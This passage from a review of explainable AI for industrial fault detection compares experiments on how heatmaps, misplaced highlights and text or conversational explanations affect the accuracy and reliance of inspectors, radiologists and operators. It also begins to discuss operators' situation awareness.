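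The Boxberg and Idaho participants both asked to see expected values beside actual ones. Operators can use the comparison without knowing how the model works, which is probably much of its appeal. But the Boxberg dashboard calculates its expected trend partly from the faulty readings, so operators could place too much confidence in the feature they find easiest to understand.

Operators don't want another dashboard to keep watching. Those at Boxberg said their screens were already quite full, and suggested putting the dashboard on a separate screen or opening it only when needed. The guidebook summarises this as a preference for opening it on demand. Field operators saw no need for a mobile app, because they discuss anomalies with the control-room staff before going out. One operator suggested an alert when the anomaly score passed a threshold that each user could adjust, so that nobody would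 have to keep checking. Adjustable thresholds would suit people who want earlier warnings, but the same fault could then raise an alarm on one shift and not on the next.

Finally, operators want to decide for themselves whether to intervene. All five at Boxberg agreed that the AI may alert them but must never intervene by itself. This works only if operators know what the software can do. In the Swedish trials, a few operators thought that the forecasting model could adjust the process directly, and Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues warn that this belief could make people passive. An operator who thinks the software is already correcting a problem may leave the problem alone, even though only the operator can correct it.

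## Do explanations that point to a fault make inspectors more accurate?

Nobody tested whether the chart that the Boxberg operators liked best would have led them to the right place. Researchers have run that kind of test on factory inspection, in controlled experiments that record what people decide. In these, a detector reports that a product is faulty and a highlight on the image marks the suspected fault. The largest used factory workers and radiologists, while those that deliberately misplaced some highlights used students.

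### What inspection can tell us about control rooms

Inspectors, like control-room operators, have to accept or reject a detector's output and decide where to look first. Inspection is much easier to study because researchers can establish in advance which products are faulty, show everyone the same images, and collect hundreds of decisions from each person in an hour. A control room may have only a few real faults in a month.

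The comparison with alarms on sensor data is weak for several reasons. A photograph of a circuit board usually contains all the evidence, and an inspector can check a highlighted component at a glance. In a plant, a highlighted sensor may show only a symptom, and the operator has to follow several trends over time. Anything she does to the process also changes the readings she would use to judge the alarm, whereas an inspector's decision about one board has no effect on the next.

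### Circuit boards at Siemens

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 participants knew the products and had worked there for an average of nearly 14 years. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component.

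All 48 workers saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and the detector's quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly chose 26 of the workers to also see a heatmap, which coloured the areas that differed most from faultless boards.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% |
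| Followed the detector when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled the detector when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

The heatmap raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0, and didn't slow them down. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects, so someone who approved everything would score 50%.

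Most of the improvement came from workers overruling the detector less often when it was right. The detector classified 195 of the 200 boards correctly. Workers who saw only the score wrongly overruled it on about 13 of these, while those who had the heatmap did so on about three.

There is less evidence on over-reliance. The detector made three false alarms and missed two defects, according to a supplement by Senoner and colleagues. The percentages in the table imply that workers without the heatmap followed the detector in 15 of their 110 decisions about these five boards, while those with the heatmap followed it in 4 of 130. The difference is clear, but every worker judged the same five boards, so it doesn't show how they would have dealt with other mistakes, such as a heatmap that lit up the wrong part of a defective board.

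The detector alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so the average worker with only the score would have done better by always following the detector. Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 were more accurate than the detector, although the group's average was less than one percentage point higher.

Conditions were also easier than in most control rooms. About 90% of the detector's alarms were real, because 14% of the boards were defective. If only one board in 100 had a defect, about 35% of the same detector's alarms would be real, similar to the earlier example of rare faults. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common than in the workers' normal jobs, but think this mattered little because both groups saw the same images. That is a fair defence of the comparison between the groups, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be for someone who has spent the day dismissing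 false alarms.

The researchers point out that the heatmap contains no extra information "from an AI perspective", since the score is the same with or without it. But it shows the worker where the suspected fault is, which the score does not. The gain may therefore come mainly from knowing where to look rather than from understanding the detector. Consistent with this, the heatmap still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when the researchers repeated the task with online workers who had no experience of the products.

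### Radiologists and chest X-rays

In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. The detector was right about 45 of the images. Again, some participants saw only its score, while others also saw a heatmap.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Images with lesions correctly identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
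| Followed the detector when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the detector when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Radiologists with heatmaps had 4.7 points higher balanced accuracy (1.1 to 8.3). They didn't find more lesions, but they reported fewer that weren't there.

People shown heatmaps also followed the detector more often whether it was right or wrong, as we would expect if the explanation made every output more convincing. They were still more accurate overall because the detector was usually right. At the rates in the table, heatmaps add about eight correct decisions per 100 images when the detector is right about 90% of the time. If the detector were right only half the time, heatmaps would add between one and two at the same rates.

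The factory workers became better at rejecting wrong outputs, but the radiologists did not. One likely reason is that a worker can compare a highlighted component with the picture of a good board, while a radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion. An operator's task when looking at a highlighted trend is probably more like the radiologist's.

### Thirty people and some faulty chocolate

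Unlike these two experiments, the one in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) varied whether the heatmap pointed to the right place. To do this, the researchers invented the detector's verdicts and placed the highlights by hand.

Thirty people, mostly students, judged images of a mould containing 81 chocolate bars. A faulty mould had one small defect, such as an air bubble, a hair or a fracture. Before each image, a message showed the detector's verdict, either "faulty" or "okay". The participant then had five seconds to decide. Everyone completed one block of 90 images with only the verdict, and another in which a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Half started with the verdict-only block.

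The system was completely right in 70% of the images. In another 10%, the misplaced highlights, it correctly gave the verdict "faulty" but drew the box around an intact bar instead of the real fault. In the block without boxes, these cases looked like any other correct alarm.

| Condition | Images | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection (box on the fault) | 42 | 19.3% | 5.0% |
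| Misplaced highlight (fault elsewhere) | 9 | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| Miss (fault present, verdict "okay", no box) | 9 | 23.3% | 25.9% |
| Correct rejection (no fault, no box) | 21 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| False alarm (no fault, box on an intact bar) | 9 | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| All images | 90 | 14.3% | 8.7% |

Overall, the boxes cut errors by more than a third and reduced the average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. But the error rate changed significantly in only two of the five conditions, rising in one and falling in the other. If the conditions count equally, nearly all of the benefit disappears, with an average error rate of 13.9% without boxes and 13.5% with them. The overall gain depends on the ratio of 42 correct highlights to nine misplaced ones.

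The participants had also inspected some moulds without help. They made fewer errors with the boxes than when working unaided, while the verdict alone made no difference. This again suggests that people benefit mainly from being told where to look.

### What their eyes did

An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, with usable data from 29 of them. When the box was in the right place, they looked at the fault in 98.4% of images, up from 85.6% without boxes. When it was misplaced, the figure fell from 85.8% to 75.5%. They spent 0.7 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 1.2 seconds without a box.

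When the highlight box was misplaced, participants looked at it, found an intact bar and often concluded that the alarm was false instead of searching elsewhere. Response times alone would not have shown this, because participants took about as long with misplaced boxes as with no boxes. They spent less time searching, but used the time they saved to look at the box.

People rejected a correct alarm because they took the box to be all of the detector's evidence. If they had accepted the verdict without looking at anything, they would have been right every time. In the terms used for control rooms, they relied too much on the explanation and too little on the detector, which is an unusual form of over-reliance. A researcher who counted only how often people agreed with the detector might have mistaken the result for healthy scepticism.

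When the alarm was false, the same habit did not lead to more errors than working without boxes. Participants checked the box, saw that the bar was intact and correctly approved the mould, half a second faster than they did without boxes.

People differed widely in how much they searched when a highlight was misplaced. A few stopped almost at once, a few searched extensively, and most fell in between. Müller and colleagues found no clear division between careful and careless people. Even those who missed the fault had usually looked at part of the mould outside the highlight.

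### A harder version

The first experiment mixed very easy faults with very hard ones. Participants made errors on 4.1% of images with air bubbles or nuts, but on 45.3% of those with fractures. The mould was also unevenly lit, and the unaided blocks may have encouraged them to rely on their own judgement.

For a second experiment, Müller and colleagues recruited 30 new participants, used only fractures and made the lighting uniform by copying one bar across the whole mould. They dropped the unaided blocks and increased each block to 150 images, with the five conditions in the same proportions. (They had to replace four people, including one who fell asleep and one who judged the detector instead of the chocolate.)

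| Condition | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Miss | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correct rejection | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| All images | 24.3% | 12.5% |

With harder faults, both the benefit and the harm more than doubled. Average decision time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. When the box was misplaced, participants looked at the real fault in just over half the images, compared with three-quarters when there were no boxes. More participants than before decided a mould was fine without looking outside the box.

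Error rates were similar after a misplaced highlight (54.1%) and a miss (50.9%). Without highlights, people found more faults when the verdict was "faulty" than when it was "okay", so a correct alarm was useful even without a location. A misplaced highlight cancelled that advantage. If a detector's alarms are usually right but its highlights are unreliable, developers might do better to show only the alarm.

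### Is it unreasonable to stop at an empty box?

In these experiments, a box around an intact bar meant either a false alarm or a misplaced highlight. The two were equally common, so there was an even chance that the mould had a fault elsewhere. Participants couldn't have known this at the start, because nobody had told them how often the system would be wrong.

Müller and colleagues suggest two reasons why people stopped. People may not have realised that a detector can be right even when its explanation is wrong, or they may have wanted to avoid the effort of searching 81 bars. Müller and colleagues compare the task with deciding whether a picture shows a dog. If the highlight fell on the grass, nobody would conclude that there was no dog, because they could see the dog at once.

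In a plant, the habit could look even more sensible. The earlier example of rare faults had 9.5 true alarms and 19.8 false ones. Suppose the explanation points to the wrong sensor in a tenth of the true alarms, and the highlighted sensor looks normal in those cases and in every false alarm. An operator who dismissed alarms whenever the highlighted sensor looked normal would be right about 95% of the time. But she would also dismiss a tenth of the faults the detector had caught, and she might not find out for weeks.

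### Earlier warnings from mammograms and luggage

Psychologists have studied the effects of marking possible targets on images for at least three decades. The marks, called cues, are usually arrows, circles or boxes. Müller and colleagues describe several results that resemble their own. In a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues (2004), when the computer marked an unaffected area on an image that contained cancer, readers tended to conclude that the patient was free of cancer. In luggage screening, Goh and colleagues (2005) found that screeners became better at spotting marked targets but missed more unmarked ones, an effect researchers call attentional tunnelling.

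The cues that help most also tend to do the most harm when they are wrong. When researchers marked possible tumours on chest X-rays with complete circles, people found more of the tumours inside the marks and fewer outside them than with broken outlines. People also search less once they have learned to depend on reliable cues. A better explanation method would misplace fewer highlights, but each misplaced one might therefore be more likely to mislead.

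Even a correct highlight can lead inspectors to stop searching too soon if there is more than one fault. In another chocolate experiment from Müller's laboratory, the highlights sometimes marked only some of the faults in a mould. A small group of participants stopped looking for more faults once they had seen a highlighted one. A plant can easily have more than one fault at once, such as a drifting sensor and a fouled condenser.

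Earlier studies often found that false alarms harmed accuracy the most, because a cue could persuade people that something harmless was a target. This didn't happen in the chocolate experiments, where intact bars were easy to recognize. The difference matters for control rooms because a bump in a temperature trend, like a shadow on an X-ray, is more ambiguous, and an operator who is told to look at it may well see a fault that isn't there.

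### When the question is how bad the fault is

Many inspection decisions have no clearly right answer. Müller and Knoll tested whether a heatmap can change what people regard as acceptable (*Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, conference abstract, 2025). Every chocolate bar in their experiment was faulty. Participants rated how severe the fault was and decided whether to keep or discard the bar. In half the trials, a heatmap showed what had led the detector to judge the bar faulty.

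On average, the heatmaps made no difference, but their effect varied with the image. Participants who saw a heatmap discarded more chocolate when the fault was large but hard to notice, and less when it was smaller and more conspicuous.

These shifts appeared only when people relied entirely on the heatmap without inspecting the original image. That suggests checking the image protects against them, although people who choose to check may differ in other ways. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much the shifts would matter on a production line.

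Plant engineers make many decisions of this kind. An engineer may agree that a condenser is fouled and still have to decide whether cleaning it can wait until the next shutdown. A chart that attributes 80% of an alarm to fouling doesn't show how severe the fouling is, but someone who looks only at the chart could read the 80% as a measure of severity.

### How often does the highlight have to be right?

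The average results seem to conflict until we take account of how often each system was right. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of highlighted images, carried out mostly with lay people. Of the 47 that compared highlights with no explanation, 55% found a benefit, 30% found a cost and 70% found no effect in at least one of their comparisons. (One study could report all three.)

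Highlights helped people judge the image itself only when the AI was right. When people had to judge the AI, for instance by working out whether it relied on an irrelevant part of the image, highlights usually helped more when it was wrong. A developer looking for flaws in a detector may therefore find highlights useful for reasons that don't apply to an inspector using the same detector at work.

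Müller also found that highlights rarely helped people with difficult classifications, including medical ones, because knowing where to look doesn't tell them what they are seeing. Highlights worked better when the main difficulty was finding something. The review searched for studies up to February 2024, too early to include the Siemens result. That result fits this account, because the detector was nearly always right and the main difficulty with a small missing component is finding it.

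The chocolate experiments make it possible to estimate how accurate the highlights need to be. Suppose the detector has correctly reported a fault, and a share *m* of its highlights are misplaced. If a correct highlight reduces errors by *b* percentage points and a misplaced one increases them by *c*, the average gain is

gain = *b*(1 − *m*) − *cm*

In the first experiment, *b* was 14.3 and *c* was 10.2. In the second, they were 30.8 and 24.8.

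| Share of highlights misplaced | Errors avoided per 100 true alarms, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3 | 30.8 |
| 10% | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| 25% | 8.2 | 16.9 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 75% | −4.1 | −10.9 |

The gain reaches zero when the share of highlights on faulty moulds that are misplaced is *b*/(*b* + *c*), which is 58% in the first experiment and 55% in the second. The actual share in both was about 18%, or nine of every 51. This gives a gain of about 10 per 100 true alarms in the first experiment. True alarms made up 51 of the 90 images and the other conditions hardly changed, so the gain over all images should be between five and six points, which matches the observed gain.

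Each of these errors is a real fault that somebody overlooked, so they can reasonably be added and subtracted. The assumption that *b* and *c* stay the same is weaker. People who kept finding empty boxes would probably learn to ignore them, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit. If very few boxes were misplaced, *c* would probably rise as people came to depend on them.

Explanations of sensor data may well fall in the lower half of the table. In the water-treatment tests by Mishra and colleagues, the better method ranked about 54% of the root-cause signals in its top three, and KernelSHAP ranked less than 6% there. If every root cause left out of the top three had the same effect as a misplaced box, the better method would prevent only 3 to 5 errors per 100 true alarms, and KernelSHAP would add 9 to 22. This comparison is very rough, partly because a sensor that shows only a symptom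 can still lead an operator to the right machine, while a box on the wrong chocolate bar doesn't lead an inspector to the faulty one.

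## Who is misled by a wrong explanation, and does its form matter?

The students who stopped searching at an empty box could see that it was empty, but an operator often can't tell as quickly whether a chart points to the wrong sensor. Whether she notices may depend on what she knows about the equipment and on whether the explanation is a chart, a picture or a few fluent sentences. The evidence on expertise includes interviews about bearing faults. The evidence on form comes from controlled experiments in other fields, none of which included plant operators.

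### Long experience is not the same as knowledge

Zhao, Castelle and Turkay (2025) studied how people use explanations when diagnosing bearing faults. Unlike most studies comparing "experts" with "novices", theirs separated experience from knowledge. Their interviews suggested three patterns.

| Experience | Knowledge | How people used the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Understood them but relied on them less |
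| Long | Lower | Were more easily misled |
| Little practice | Good | Trusted them but used them poorly |

Suppose a bearing has nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they travel round, on a shaft that turns 25 times a second. The balls would hit a crack in the outer ring 9/2 × 25 × (1 − 0.2) = 90 times a second, and a crack in the inner ring 9/2 × 25 × (1 + 0.2) = 135 times a second. A detector reports damage to the outer ring, but its explanation highlights a peak at 135 hertz, the frequency expected from a crack in the inner ring.

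An engineer who knows the formula can see that the explanation doesn't fit the diagnosis. A technician who has replaced hundreds of bearings but rarely works with frequency charts may see only a sharp peak, which is what damage usually looks like. A new graduate may know the formula but not that a neighbouring gearbox on this machine has always produced a peak near 135 hertz.

The second pattern matters most for plants because they tend to defer to long-serving staff. If a plant gives more weight to feedback from experienced operators, as the EXPLAIN Project recommends, those who are easily misled could train the detector on mistakes that its own explanations encouraged.

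Interviews can reveal patterns like these because people can say why they believed or doubted an explanation, but they can't reliably show how common each pattern is or what causes it. For example, people with long experience and less formal knowledge may also be older, do different jobs or be less used to the software. It's also unclear whether the most expert group was right to rely less on the explanations, because that depends on how accurate the explanations were.

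Controlled experiments on expertise have used easier subjects to recruit for. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. The explanation was either a short text or a set of example images, and some explanations didn't match the species the AI had named. These wrong explanations affected both how people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. An earlier bird experiment found that wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts, according to Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

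That partly matches the bearing interviews, since people who knew the subject were harder to fool. But birdwatchers usually gain experience and knowledge together, so we can't tell from these experiments which of the two protected them.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation doesn't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had done well or badly in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation, and participants tended to stick with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs, and an operator with a firm opinion about her condenser may be just as hard to persuade, whether or not she is right.

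### Asking questions about a drone alarm

Language models can answer an operator's questions about an alarm, so she doesn't have to read several charts. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how people rely on the alarm. The study's detector used network traffic and flight data to look for cyberattacks on drones. Like the detectors in the building studies, it was an XGBoost model with SHAP explanations.

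The 57 participants all had some background in AI or machine learning, but the paper doesn't describe them as working drone operators. The researchers split them into three equal groups. One saw only the detector's verdict. Another had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, charts of general trends and a tool for changing the readings to see how the verdict would change. The third could get the same information by questioning Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024.

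Everyone judged the same 20 alerts before and after using their interface. The researchers chose alerts so that the detector was right about 14 and wrong about six. They included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and correct verdicts with low ones, so that nobody could succeed by simply trusting high scores.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
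| Switching to the detector's verdict | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Trust ratings were almost the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the conversational interface (4.23), and people switched their judgement about equally often with each. But relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which people kept a correct first judgement despite a wrong verdict, was 29% with the dashboard and only 11% with the conversation.

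The conversation group asked questions and was right 71% of the time, barely better than the 70% it would have scored by accepting every verdict.

The averages also give the following rough count of which verdicts people accepted, assuming they either accepted or rejected each one.

| Verdicts accepted | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, out of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
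| Wrong verdicts, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Seen this way, the dashboard did fairly well, because people accepted more of the right verdicts and no more of the wrong ones. This is hard to reconcile with its low self-reliance score, unless the dashboard also helped some people reject wrong verdicts they had first accepted, which the score doesn't count. The conversation seems to have brought the same benefit, but also to have led to about one extra wrong verdict being accepted for every two people.

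Even that difference is uncertain. Each group had only 19 people, and each person's self-reliance score rested on six wrong verdicts at most. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, the gap of 18 points between the two interfaces has a standard error of about 12 points, so it could easily be chance. The gap of 46 points between the conversation and no explanation is much safer. (The published test statistics for the reliance measures look too large for 57 people, perhaps because the analysis counted several results from the same person separately.)

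Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the language model's coherent account made it easy to accept a verdict without inspecting the evidence, while the dashboard kept the raw data in view. They didn't record what people checked, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### Words and highlights on chest X-rays

A larger experiment gives better evidence that text can be too persuasive. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images, 20 with each kind of support: the AI's suggested finding alone, the suggestion with highlights on the image, the suggestion with a short text, or all three. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition. The texts came from a model trained on real radiology reports, so they sounded like a colleague's notes.

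Across all the images, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people given only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those given text and highlights, and 6.2 points less accurate than those given only highlights. The text made people more likely to agree with the AI's mistakes, and adding highlights removed much of that effect.

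Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, not how faithful it was to the AI. The ratings gave four combinations, which Kayser and colleagues named:

| | AI's suggestion is wrong | AI's suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Less correct explanation** | Revealing | Confusing |
| **More correct explanation** | Misleading | Convincing |

People did better when the AI's suggestion and its explanation were both good or both bad. When the suggestion was wrong, a poor explanation helped people notice the mistake, while a good one made it harder to notice. In the latter "misleading" combination, people given text explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people given no explanation.

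The earlier false alarm about a clean condenser, set off by a new recipe, could mislead an operator in the same way. Suppose she reads in the explanation that the valve is unusually far open while the pressure remains steady. If she checks both statements and finds them true, she may accept the alarm, although the facts fit the new recipe just as well.

In the "confusing" combination, where the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was poor, people given only text were 6.6 points more accurate than those given highlights, because the bad text didn't deter them from accepting the suggestion. So people with text followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong and whether the text was good or bad. Across all images, they agreed with it 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation.

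Doctors also liked the text, and about 78% ranked the text-only version first or second of the four. They thought the version with highlights was about 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the classifier was the same. A developer who relied on these ratings would have good reason to drop the highlights and keep the text. But the version that combined them was nearly as popular and was ranked first slightly more often. People took 43.1 seconds per image with the combined version, compared with 36.0 with no explanation, and this delay would matter more in an alarm flood than in a clinic.

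The explanations in the experiment differed in content as well as form. The texts could mention the size, severity and certainty of a finding, which a coloured patch on an image can't show. Some of the effect may therefore come from the additional detail rather than the use of words. The drone experiment controlled for this better, because both interfaces used the same calculations, but it was much smaller.

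Text explanations are not always worse. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which written explanations improved non-experts' performance, while features such as highlights could lead to over-reliance. The safer conclusion from the X-ray research is that a second form of explanation can help people check the first if it gives them something to compare with the evidence.

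### How wrong can an explanation be before it stops helping?

In the X-ray experiment, people could rely on their training. Baer and colleagues removed that possibility to test how much an explanation's correctness matters by itself. They made artificial curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A simulated AI put a curve in Class A if the hidden feature was a peak and in Class B if it was a valley. A coloured band marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used to classify it.

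The 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, didn't know this rule. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, learning after each one whether they were right, and then for 20 more without feedback. The Swedish researchers also used this kind of test, called forward simulation, with mine and mill operators.

For one group, the band always covered the hidden feature exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted the band sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature.

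| Overlap between band and feature | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The results with overlaps of 70% and 55% were clearly worse than with a fully correct band, and hardly differed from each other. It is unclear whether an overlap of 85% does any harm, because the estimated loss was 6.6 points but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

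People learned almost nothing from the band, even though it covered most of the right place. The hidden feature was 30 points wide, so a 70% overlap means the band was only nine points off. But people who looked at the middle of the band would have seen the side of a peak or valley, where the curve was rising or falling. Many participants did describe the AI's rule as something to do with trends. A small error in position can therefore give people a plausible but wrong idea of what to look for.

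Better explanations also didn't help everyone equally. With a fully correct band, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed close to guessing. When the band was 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15. Of the 23 who did well, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a different rule, and two saw no pattern, so some had learned to use the band without being able to say what it meant.

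People were poor judges of their own understanding. At an overlap of 55%, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although only two of the 48 could say what it was doing. Ratings were somewhat related to performance when the band was fully correct, but this relationship mostly disappeared when the band was wrong. If plants rely on asking operators whether an explanation makes sense, developers may learn least about the explanations that most need fixing.

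The experiment had no group without a band, so it can't show whether a badly placed band is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so participants who understood the explanation never had to consider whether the AI was using a bad rule, as an engineer looking at a real detector needs to do.

### The right alarm for the wrong reason

If a detector is right but its explanation is wrong, an operator who follows the detector will still make the right decision. The explanation may mislead her later, when she has to diagnose the same fault without the detector. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, a term from research on how false information distorts memory.

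In one study, 160 Americans classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They judged six photographs alone, then 12 with the help assigned to their group, then another six alone. The AI's advice was always correct, but in one group it came with a wrong explanation that described features of another style. The language model GPT-4o wrote both the right and wrong explanations, and the researchers checked them.

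| | No AI | Advice only | Advice, right explanation | Advice, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, before (worked back from reported gains) | 54% | 52% | 59% | 52% |
| With the AI | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Alone, afterwards | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for explaining the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Wrong explanations did the clearest harm while people were working with the AI. People who saw them were 6.5 points less accurate than those who saw right ones, because they more often rejected correct advice. The wrong explanations made some people doubt a reliable AI, which in a control room would be under-reliance.

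The evidence for harm afterwards is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Working alone, people who had seen wrong explanations were 9.2 points less accurate than those who had seen right ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085), and the researchers say it doesn't support their hypothesis. The group with right explanations also began nearly seven points ahead, so it improved by only 2.5 points more. People given wrong explanations still improved by about 11 points, presumably because they had seen 12 buildings correctly labelled.

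People who had seen wrong explanations learned to give the right answer about as often as people who had received advice alone but, more worryingly, they had a worse grasp of why it was right. When asked to describe each style of building, they scored significantly lower than the advice-only group. They also scored lower than people who had seen right explanations, although that difference could be chance.

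Wrong explanations can mislead trainee operators because a plant's feedback usually confirms the diagnosis but not the reason for it. Suppose a trainee sees several correct alarms for a fouled condenser, and each explanation wrongly lists the feed rate first. Maintenance staff find deposits in the condenser every time, so she has good evidence that the alarms are right. She may also reasonably conclude that a high feed rate is a sign of fouling, and nothing in the maintenance records will show her that it isn't.

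The mistake shows up only when she has to work without the alarm. If the detector misses a fouled condenser when the feed rate is low, she may rule out fouling because the sign she learned to look for isn't there. An instructor who checked only whether she gave the right diagnosis during training would have seen nothing wrong.

The effect could be larger or smaller with condensers than with photographs of buildings. The participants had read a correct description of each style at the start and could reopen it while working with the AI, and the whole session lasted about 15 minutes. A trainee might see the same wrong explanation for months with no such description beside it, but she would also talk to experienced colleagues, who might correct her.

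### What should carry over to a control room

The X-ray result about matching the explanation to the alarm seems the most likely to hold in control rooms, because people in both jobs use the quality of an explanation to judge the advice that comes with it. That helps them only if the detector's bad alarms tend to come with bad explanations. Developers can check this before any operator sees the system by having process engineers rate explanations of known true and false alarms without telling them which are which. If the explanations of false alarms get equally good ratings, they won't help operators tell false alarms from true ones.

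Fluent text will probably also make operators more inclined to agree, especially those who are new or on a busy shift, since they have the most reason to accept a clear sentence and move on. The experiments may overstate the effect for experienced operators. The drone participants had no stated experience of drones and could rely only on the interface, while an operator knows what the column was doing an hour ago and can ask someone to check a gauge. Current language models write more persuasively than the ones in these experiments but are also more often right, so it is hard to guess whether the effect is larger or smaller today.

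Showing a named sensor's trend next to the text would be the nearest equivalent to adding highlights to an X-ray. It should help when the text is plainly wrong about that sensor, but it won't help much in the condenser example, where the text is true and the trend confirms it. There the operator needs to see information missing from the text, such as the change of recipe.

The figures from the artificial curves shouldn't be used as limits for a plant, because naming the right sensor 70% of the time isn't the same as highlighting a band with 70% overlap, and because operators know what their signals mean. The finding that a slightly misplaced explanation can teach people the wrong pattern is still worth taking seriously wherever a display highlights part of a trend.

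A test with operators would need to vary independently whether the alarm is correct, whether the explanation is correct, and whether the explanation appears as a chart, text or both. That makes 12 combinations, so five cases of each would mean 60 decisions per operator. The chart and the text would have to contain the same facts, or the test would confuse form with content, as the X-ray study did. Researchers should also measure process knowledge with a short test instead of assuming it from years of service, since the bearing interviews suggest that the two can have opposite effects. A few weeks later, the same operators could diagnose new faults on a simulator with the detector switched off, and say which readings led them to each answer.

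## Does decision support weaken operators' own understanding of the plant?

Decision support software detects faults and recommends what to do about them. If following its advice saves an operator from working out what has gone wrong, she can end up knowing less about her plant, even when the advice is correct. She may not notice the loss until the software misses a fault or recommends something that doesn't work. The most direct evidence comes from one simulator experiment on decision support, whose participants were mostly chemical engineering students.

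### Measuring what an operator knows

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what the plant is doing, what that means and what will happen next. If a storage tank is losing pressure, for example, the operator might notice that less nitrogen is flowing in, realise that the control valve has failed, and expect the pressure to keep falling while the pump draws liquid out.

Researchers can ask an operator about the plant while a scenario is running and score her answers. This method, called the situation present assessment method (SPAM), tests what she knows at the time, but the questions interrupt her.

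They can instead ask her to rate her own awareness afterwards. The usual questionnaire, SART (situation awareness rating technique), combines ten ratings:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The operator's rating of her own understanding covers the information she had and how familiar the situation was. Demand covers how unstable, complex and changeable it seemed, and supply covers how much attention she could give it. Her score is understanding minus demand plus supply, so totals of 12, 15 and 16 give a score of 13. If the software makes the same situation feel calmer and demand drops to 10, her score rises to 18, although she understands no more than before. She also can't lower her rating because of something she never noticed.

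Eye tracking can show that an operator never looked at the nitrogen flow, but looking at a reading or an explanation doesn't prove that she understood it.

### Several papers, one experiment

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment, which used the simulated formaldehyde plant and overheating reactor described earlier. The 92 participants were students and a few doctoral candidates and professors, with an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four equal groups, each with more support than the one before.

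| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

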